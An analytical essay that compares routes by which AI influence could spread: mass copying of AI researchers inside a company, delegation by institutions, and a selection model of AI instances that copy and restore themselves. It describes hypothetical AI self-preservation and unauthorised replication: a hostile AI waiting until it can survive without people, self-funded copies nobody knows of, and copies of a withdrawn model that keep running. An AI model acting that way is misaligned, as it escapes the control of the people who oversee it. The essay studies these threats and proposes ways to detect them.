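*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the best-known argument that AI could advance quickly if companies run many copies of it. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer at 30 times human speed, according to Knowt's study notes, *AI 2027*. The best reason to take this route seriously is that a copied AI researcher needs no training and can help build its own successor. All of this can happen inside one company, before most of the public has adopted the technology.

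Writers who expect influence to grow through delegation can reply that copies need authority as well as speed. A summary of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes OpenBrain turning into a corporation of AIs under a shrinking number of sidelined humans, which somebody has to allow. Copies can also achieve little without other resources. In the scenario, 200,000 copies running at 30 times human speed do the work of 6 million programmers, yet AI progress is only four times as fast because compute for experiments is scarce. *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's writers, also acknowledges that a hostile AI would wait until it had automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

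The best reason to expect AI influence to grow through delegation is that institutions have their own motives for handing work and judgement to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues argue in their case for gradual disempowerment. The counterargument is that banks, courts and ministries may take decades to hand over their decisions, and a company that automated AI research could produce far more capable systems before they did.

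Delegation to AI can spread very fast inside an AI company. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1% six months earlier. AI "leads" a task when agents complete most of it while people supervise. The log odds that AI leads a task rose by at least 3.5 in half a year, or 7.1 a year. The log odds that an American employee uses AI daily rose by only 0.54 between August 2025 and August 2026, so the change at Anthropic was at least 13 times as fast. The comparison is loose because one figure counts tasks and the other counts people, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

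This favours the view that AI companies will change long before most other institutions. It gives less support to the idea that copying alone sets the pace, since Anthropic's managers had to hand over the work, and they have kept the most important decisions. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to deploy a model, and that they have delegated these decisions least.

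AI systems depend on people, which also gives people some control over which systems spread. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this with AI instances that earn resources and use them to create more instances. An instance can put all its resources into copying itself, or use a fraction c of them to help people. In each training cycle, with probability p, a failure hits every instance of a family of models at once, and people then choose which to restore.

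If people restore only the instances that helped them and give no other reward, and the AI cannot restore itself, selection favours helping in a fraction p/c of cases, where p is the chance of failure and c is the cost of helping. With p at 2% and c at 10%, that fraction is 20%. Once AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, selection favours no helping at all. The exact threshold depends on invented inputs, but the reasoning suggests that giving AI systems the power to repair and restart themselves matters more than giving them ordinary work.

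### Observations that would tell the routes apart

The easiest place to start is with who pays for the compute. If customers pay and the number of copies follows sales, recruitment sets the pace. If a developer's own agents take a growing share of its machines while sales are flat, internal copying does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how compute is split between customers and internal agents, because a growing company will use more for both. If a company triples its compute and internal agents still use 5% of it, the company has only grown. If their share rises from 5% to 20%, their use has increased twelvefold. Copies that pay for their own machines, with no customer or manager aware of them, would point to an unauthorised population.

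Investors often pay for compute years before customers do, which complicates this test. It would therefore help to know who can redirect that compute. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how much compute agents may use for experiments at their own discretion.

The order of events also helps show what sets the pace. When a habit spreads among employees, usage should rise first, and decisions should change later, as people stop checking the output. When an institution delegates decisions, such as a bank letting software approve small loans, a rule changes first and usage jumps afterwards. If usage jumps as soon as a new data centre opens, with no change in rules or prices, customers had been waiting for compute. To apply this test, researchers would need dated records of how often people overrule a system.

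How customers respond when a model is replaced shows what its influence depended on. Willison (2026) quotes figures on how businesses that use the payment company Ramp divided their spending among Anthropic's models in July 2026. Opus 4.8 received 28% and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, received 1.7%. Opus 5, released on July 24, already had 3.5%. This suggests that customers switch to new versions fairly readily and are loyal to the company or the product. But 6.9% still went to the older Opus 4.6, and one month of spending cannot show whether the same businesses switched.

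Replacing a model with one that gives different advice would reveal more. If a hospital did this and its doctors' decisions changed the next day, the doctors had been following the old model; if their decisions stayed the same, they had been deciding for themselves. If copies of a withdrawn model kept running after its developer and customers had switched to the replacement, the copies had not depended on the consent of either group.
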